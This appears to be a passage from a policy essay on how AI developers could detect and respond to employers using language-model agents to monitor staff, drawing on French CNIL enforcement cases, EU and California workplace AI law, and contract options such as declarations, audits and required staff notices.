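AWS could still do much of what Microsoft did. It could check whether the firm had a Bedrock account, which models it used and whether the account was active on the date of the ranking. These records wouldn't show the search's purpose, though the leaked ranking might. They would make it harder for the firm to deny having run the search. AWS could then email the firm asking for the monitoring notice and evidence that staff had agreed to the search, and suspend its access to the model if it didn't reply.

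In version A, the firm could answer with the notice and the record of the theft. If it had no signed consent, AWS would have to decide what "consent" means in Anthropic's rule. In version B, the firm might ignore the email, lose access to Bedrock and open an account directly with Anthropic, which might not know that AWS had suspended the firm.

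## What workers and regulators can discover

Workplace surveillance has repeatedly come to light without help from the company that supplied the software. Someone at work notices something and tells a regulator or a journalist, and inspectors then investigate. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has handled several such cases. None of them centered on a language model, but they show that inspectors can find much that a developer can't.

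### The Amazon warehouse case

Warehouse staff at Amazon France Logistique carry scanners that record each task, and the company turned these records into measures of each person's speed and pauses. The CNIL began investigating after press articles about the warehouses, and employees also complained, according to CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024). Inspectors visited the company's offices and two warehouses in November 2019. The CNIL considered three of the measures too intrusive:

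- "Stow machine gun" flagged any item that a worker put away less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, because very fast scanning may lead to mistakes.
- "Idle time" flagged a scanner that had been inactive for ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" flagged interruptions of one to ten minutes.

The CNIL also objected that Amazon kept all of this data on every worker for 31 days. It fined the company €32 million in December 2023 and announced the fine the following month. Amazon defended its systems as a way to move staff between tasks when orders peak, and the CNIL accepted that the business needed scanners of some kind.

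Amazon appealed. In December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million, as PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m* reports. The court held that all three measures were lawful. It found, for example, that the idle-time measure ignored short pauses and that the latency measure applied only just before and after scheduled breaks. But it agreed that Amazon hadn't shown why it needed to keep every measure for 31 days. (Anthropic's retention rule also involves about a month of data, but for a different purpose, and the court objected to Amazon's lack of reasons, not to the number.)

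The main finding that survived the appeal was about how long a database kept its records, which warehouse workers could hardly have seen. The workers and the press gave the CNIL a reason to investigate, and the investigation produced the evidence. But six years passed between the inspection and the final ruling.

### Smaller employers

In December 2024 the CNIL fined a French real estate company €40,000. It had inspected the company after complaints and found monitoring software on some remote workers' computers. Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* (2025) reports that the software tracked mouse and keyboard activity, and that the company could deduct pay for unexplained pauses. The software also took screenshots, every 3 to 15 minutes according to Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025). Cameras on the premises filmed staff continuously,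 with sound, and supervisors could watch on their phones.

Much of the evidence was documentary. The employment contracts and internal documents contained too little information for staff about the monitoring. The company had never carried out an impact assessment, a written analysis of privacy risks that EU law requires for this kind of monitoring. The CNIL considered the company's small size when it set the fine. There appears to have been no appeal ruling.

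Another French case is closer to version A. After thefts from its stockrooms, the Samaritaine department store installed cameras disguised as smoke detectors in August 2023, and staff discovered them within weeks. A newspaper article appeared in November, a complaint followed, and the CNIL investigated within days, according to its *Hidden cameras* (2025). The CNIL fined the store €100,000 in September 2025.

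The CNIL accepted that hidden cameras can be lawful for a short time in exceptional circumstances. But the store had written no analysis beforehand, did not tell its data protection officer until weeks later, and recorded private conversations. The example employer in version A is in a stronger position, since it notified staff and has a record of the theft. A regulator would probably still ask what the employer wrote down before the search.

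Staff could find a fake smoke detector by looking at the ceiling, but they have no similar way to find an agent that reads a mail archive on a server.

Inspectors elsewhere have also uncovered monitoring on computers. In April 2026 Slovenia's Information Commissioner announced a fine of €71,474 for an employer that had secretly installed Spyrix Employee Monitoring, and a further €4,000 for the person responsible. The evidence included screen and sound recordings on one work device, the news site Siol reported in *Delodajalcu za prikrit nadzor računalnikov zaposlenih 71.500 evrov globe* (2026). Italy's regulator fined a manufacturer for opening employees' work email accounts beyond what the rules on "defensive controls" allow, according to Legal 500's *Workplace Data Privacy And AI Update No. 8, October 2026* (2026). Those rules cover checks that protect a company against wrongdoing, so if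 the example employer were in Italy, it would have to argue that its own checks stayed within them.

### What an inspector may do

Inspectors from the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, can enter business premises, interview any employee who may know something useful, open programs and databases, and copy documents, including contracts with IT suppliers. If a manager refuses entry, the CNIL can ask a judge to authorise the visit. If someone might destroy documents, it can get authorisation in advance without warning the company. Obstruction, which includes hiding or destroying records, carries a penalty of up to a year in prison and a €15,000 fine. CNIL (2020) adds that companies generally can't refuse by citing professional secrecy, although lawyer-client communications and journalists' secrets are exempt.

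In version B, inspectors could question the manager, read the agent's standing instructions and ask for the consent records that a developer never sees. If the firm had kept no log of the agent's requests, they could interview the programmers who built the agent. They could check the supply contract to find out whose model the agent used. The CNIL can also inspect processors, so it could ask Anthropic for its remaining data. Under ZDR, Anthropic would hold little more than account details and usage figures.

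Inspectors still need a reason to choose this firm. The CNIL's investigations come in roughly equal parts from a yearly programme of topics, complaints and reports (which can be anonymous), and its own initiative. It imposed 83 sanctions in 2025 for all kinds of data protection breaches in France, from advertising cookies to weak data security, according to Hogan Lovells' *Overview of the CNIL’s deliberations in 2025* (2026).

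### Cases that involve generative AI

No public case from 2025 or 2026 appears to show a regulator penalising an employer for using a language model to monitor staff. A list of French sanctions up to April 2026 describes none (CNIL, 2026), but it gives only the type of organisation and breach, so an entry for "data minimisation" could involve almost any technology.

The closest French cases are about whether an employer can introduce AI without consulting its works council, the elected body that represents staff. According to Mondaq's summary, a court in Nanterre ruled in February 2025 that the duty to consult applied even to a pilot, and suspended AI tools that a company was still testing. In July 2025, a court in Créteil made a similar order against a press group, according to CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*. The journalists' union SNJ names the group as Infopro Digital, which had argued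 that generative AI wasn't a new technology. The group had to switch off the tools until the consultation ended or pay €1,000 a day.

French judges have mostly sided with works councils, according to CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA*. But CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* reports that in February 2026 a Paris court ruled that Microsoft's Copilot 365 assistant didn't require consultation. None of these employers was accused of spying. The rulings are relevant because staff representatives learn through consultation that a tool exists, and probably who makes it, before anyone's mail reaches it. But the employer in version B could consult its works council about a "security assistant" without mentioning the union organisers.

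In August 2026, a federal court in California allowed wiretapping claims to proceed against Otter.ai, which makes an AI notetaker for meetings. According to Dickinson Wright's *The Boss Is Watching. Now The Law Is Watching The Boss* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the notetaker is an outside eavesdropper because it sends audio to Otter.ai's servers, trains on it and builds profiles of speakers. If they win, AI suppliers will have their own legal reason to care whether people at work have consented. A developer that only processes mail on the employer's instructions would probably have a better defence than Otter.ai.

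Workers can also find out what their employer has read when the employer relies on it to dismiss them. In a Dutch case, colleagues found a consultant's ChatGPT questions about severance pay on his work laptop while he was on sick leave, and the firm cited them among its grounds for dismissing him. A court awarded him about £6,500 in May 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Boss Checks Sick Worker's Laptop, Finds $55,000 ChatGPT Severance Chats*. AI wasn't the monitoring tool in this case. A careful employer in version B would dismiss an organiser for lateness and never mention the ranking, so the organiser wouldn't find out about it this way.

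### What the law entitles workers to know

The EU's AI Act has banned emotion detection at work since February 2025. A worker who hears of such a system can complain, but the ban doesn't require anyone to tell her that one is in use.

The EU AI Act includes a requirement that employers inform workers before using a "high-risk" AI system on them. According to Arthur Cox, high-risk systems include those intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. However, Legal 500 reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Commission had proposed a delay until December 2027 at the latest. In the meantime, workers in the EU have to rely on data protection law, which already requires employers to explain how they use staff data.

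Data protection law also lets a worker ask her employer for her personal data and for details of who received it. In principle, she could get both the ranking and the developer's name this way. The Belgian regulator recently ordered an employer to hand over five years of timesheets after one such request. But Mondaq's *Workplace Data Privacy Update No. 7, June 2026* (2026) reports that a French appeal court refused to let employees use the right to get wholesale copies of their work emails. A narrow request for "any report about me that an AI system produced" seems more likely to succeed. However, the worker would have to suspect that the report exists, her request would reveal that suspicion, and an employer with something to hide could leave the report out.

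In the United States, a worker or union can file a charge about spying on organisers with the National Labor Relations Board, normally within six months. Federal law doesn't give private-sector workers a general right to see the data their employer holds about them. Dickinson Wright reports little at the federal level except deregulation, and focuses on the states.

California's civil rights regulations on automated decisions have applied to employers since October 2025. They deal with discrimination on grounds such as race, age or disability, so they wouldn't cover version B unless the search also singled out such a group. The state's governor signed four more workplace AI bills on 30 September 2026. Three of them bear on monitoring, according to the legal briefing *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*:

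- SB 947 will require human corroboration and notice when an employer relies mainly on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. It starts on 1 July 2027.
- AB 1883 restricts AI surveillance tools that collect neural data, recognise emotions or do certain other kinds of monitoring.
- AB 1331 limits surveillance tools in places such as workplace bathrooms.

AB 1883 defines surveillance tools broadly enough to include systems that collect employees' communications, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance of Employees*. The example employer's agent would probably qualify, but the law restricts only particular uses of such tools. California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026), which is critical of the bill, notes that the state's Labor Commissioner will enforce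 it and that employees can sue. New California statutes usually take effect on 1 January, so AB 1883 and AB 1331 are probably not in force yet either.

### Getting the evidence to a developer

If a worker at the example employer found out about version B, she could write to Anthropic. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to run a reporting channel specifically for people whose employers use its models on them. To be useful, her letter would have to name the employer, the approximate date and the model. She might well not know which model it was, because firms often give their agents in-house names.

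Other people could bring evidence too, and each would probably lack something:

| Who brings it | What the developer could learn | What is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| A worker | The employer, the date, whether staff had notice | The model's name and the manager's instruction |
| A works council or union | Which tools the employer announced, and for what purpose | A secret use of an announced tool |
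| A journalist | The contents of leaked documents, perhaps the ranking | The documents themselves, if publishing them would expose a source |
| A regulator | Findings based on an inspection | Often the employer's name |
| A court | Evidence that both sides have had a chance to dispute | Sealed documents, and anything recent |

A regulator's findings are the most reliable item in the table, but a developer may never receive them. French inspectors commit a crime if they disclose what they learn, so they can't quietly alert Anthropic during a case. Few decisions are published afterwards. The CNIL published only ten of its 83 sanction decisions in 2025. It never publishes decisions made under its simplified procedure, which accounted for 67 of the 83 and mostly concerns smaller organisations.

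The Slovenian regulator named the monitoring software but not the employer. The software's supplier would therefore know that one of its Slovenian customers had broken the law, but not which one. The complainant may know who the employer is, so it might be most practical for her or her union to send the decision to the developer.

### Declarations, audits and notices

The simplest term a developer could add to its customer contracts is a signed declaration that the customer won't use the model to monitor staff without their consent. Customers already accept this as part of the usage policy, but a separate declaration would make it harder for an employer to claim later that nobody had noticed the rule.

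A promise alone wouldn't prove anything, however. In 2025 the CNIL rejected a similar reliance on promises in two cases about companies that obtained people's details through online prize draws. As Hogan Lovells explains, a partner's contractual commitment wasn't enough, and the companies had to check for themselves that people had consented. A promise without checks has the same weakness here, although the duty to check falls on companies that decide how to use the data, not on a processor such as Anthropic, and the CNIL hasn't specified how much checking is enough.

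Documents are better to request, and the obvious one for an employer in the EU is the impact assessment, which the real estate company lacked. An honest firm that monitors staff should already have one, and Anthropic could read it without seeing anyone's mail. The employer in version B could write a misleading assessment, but that would create a false record that a regulator might later find.

Audit rights would go further. Anthropic's contract for schools lets it ask how a customer uses the service, but doesn't clearly let it send someone into the personnel department. EU law requires data processing contracts to let the customer audit the processor. The example employer can therefore audit how Anthropic handles staff mail, but Anthropic has no matching right to audit the employer's reasons for sending it.

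Developers may also have a legal reason to avoid stronger rights. Job applicants are suing Workday, which sells recruitment software, over alleged discrimination. In May 2026 a judge ruled that the applicants couldn't force Workday to produce applicant data held by its customers, because its contracts gave it no right to demand that data. Dickinson Wright points out that a clause written to protect the data also kept it from the plaintiffs. If Anthropic's contracts entitled it to an employer's monitoring records, a worker suing in an American court might be able to get them through Anthropic. That would help the worker, but few customers would welcome having their records obtained this way.

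An independent auditor could reduce the confidentiality problem by inspecting the records and reporting only whether notice and consent existed. Someone would have to pay for the audit, and an auditor whom the employer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. For a firm of 2,000 people, a full audit seems proportionate only after a credible complaint or several alerts.

A required notice to staff looks more promising than any of these, because it takes little effort to provide and many people can check it. The contract could require any customer that uses the model to analyse staff communications to notify staff, name the developer and give an address for complaints. This wouldn't expose a wholly secret agent, because staff who didn't know about it wouldn't know that a notice was missing. But once anyone learned of the search, the developer could establish a breach by showing that staff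 never received the notice, which any of the 2,000 could confirm. It wouldn't have to prove why the manager wanted the ranking.

### Retaliation, false complaints and confidentiality

Complaining to Anthropic can put a worker at risk, because if Anthropic then writes to the firm about a search on 3 March, the firm will know that somebody reported it. Whistleblower laws generally protect reports to the employer or a public authority, but they may not cover a complaint to the employer's software supplier.

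Routine checks would give complainants some protection. Many CNIL inspections come from its yearly programme or its own initiative, so a visit doesn't prove that anyone complained. A developer could do something similar. If Anthropic asked 20 randomly chosen customers a month for their monitoring notices, plus two customers that were the subject of complaints, an employer that received a letter would have only a 9% chance (2 in 22) of being one of the two. The 20 other customers would have to do paperwork even though nobody had accused them of anything. The letters would also have to be identical, with no mention of 3 March.

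Complaints can also be false. A dismissed employee or a competitor could invent one, and many honest workers would struggle to tell a search for organisers from an ordinary security scan. In version A, the thief has the strongest motive to complain, because he or she wants the investigation to stop. A complaint alone should therefore lead to a request for documents or a review of any stored text the developer is allowed to read, but not to a suspension.

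Sending evidence to the developer can also cause harm. A worker who attaches her colleagues' messages exposes their private affairs to another company and may break her own contract. Developers could limit the harm by asking only for the employer's name, the date, the tool and what staff had been told. If a case needs more evidence than that, it is safer to send it to a regulator or a lawyer.

### Who should police employers

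Some would argue that none of this is a software supplier's job, because legislatures decide what employers may do, inspectors establish the facts and courts correct mistakes. The Amazon case supports this view. The CNIL had inspectors on site and took four years to decide, and the Council of State still overturned its findings on three measures. A developer would decide faster and with far less evidence, and an employer that disagreed would have to appeal to the same developer. It is also uncomfortable for an American company to define consent in a French warehouse, especially when it can change the definition by revising its policy.

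The main reply is that the law is weak, slow or absent in many places. An American worker who acts alone in criticising management may have no federal protection. The EU has postponed its requirement to tell workers about high-risk AI, and Britain has only consulted on whether employers should have to negotiate with staff representatives over monitoring. Even where the law is strong, a €40,000 fine two years after the monitoring ended does little for someone who lost pay or a job. A developer that declines to supply a customer also isn't claiming the powers of a state. Anthropic and OpenAI have both banned users who appeared to work for Chinese police or security services. Those users' surveillance was presumably legal in China, so neither company leaves the matter entirely to local law.

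The reply seems right that developers may have such a rule, but the argument for the state is stronger on who should establish the facts. In France, a developer could reasonably wait for the CNIL's decision and act on it, as long as someone informed the developer of it. In a country without an effective regulator, the developer's rule matters more, but there are no inspectors to supply the evidence. If a worker there reported version B, Anthropic could ask the firm for its monitoring notice. If the firm wrote one only after being asked, Anthropic would have to weigh it against the employee's statement that she had never seen it.
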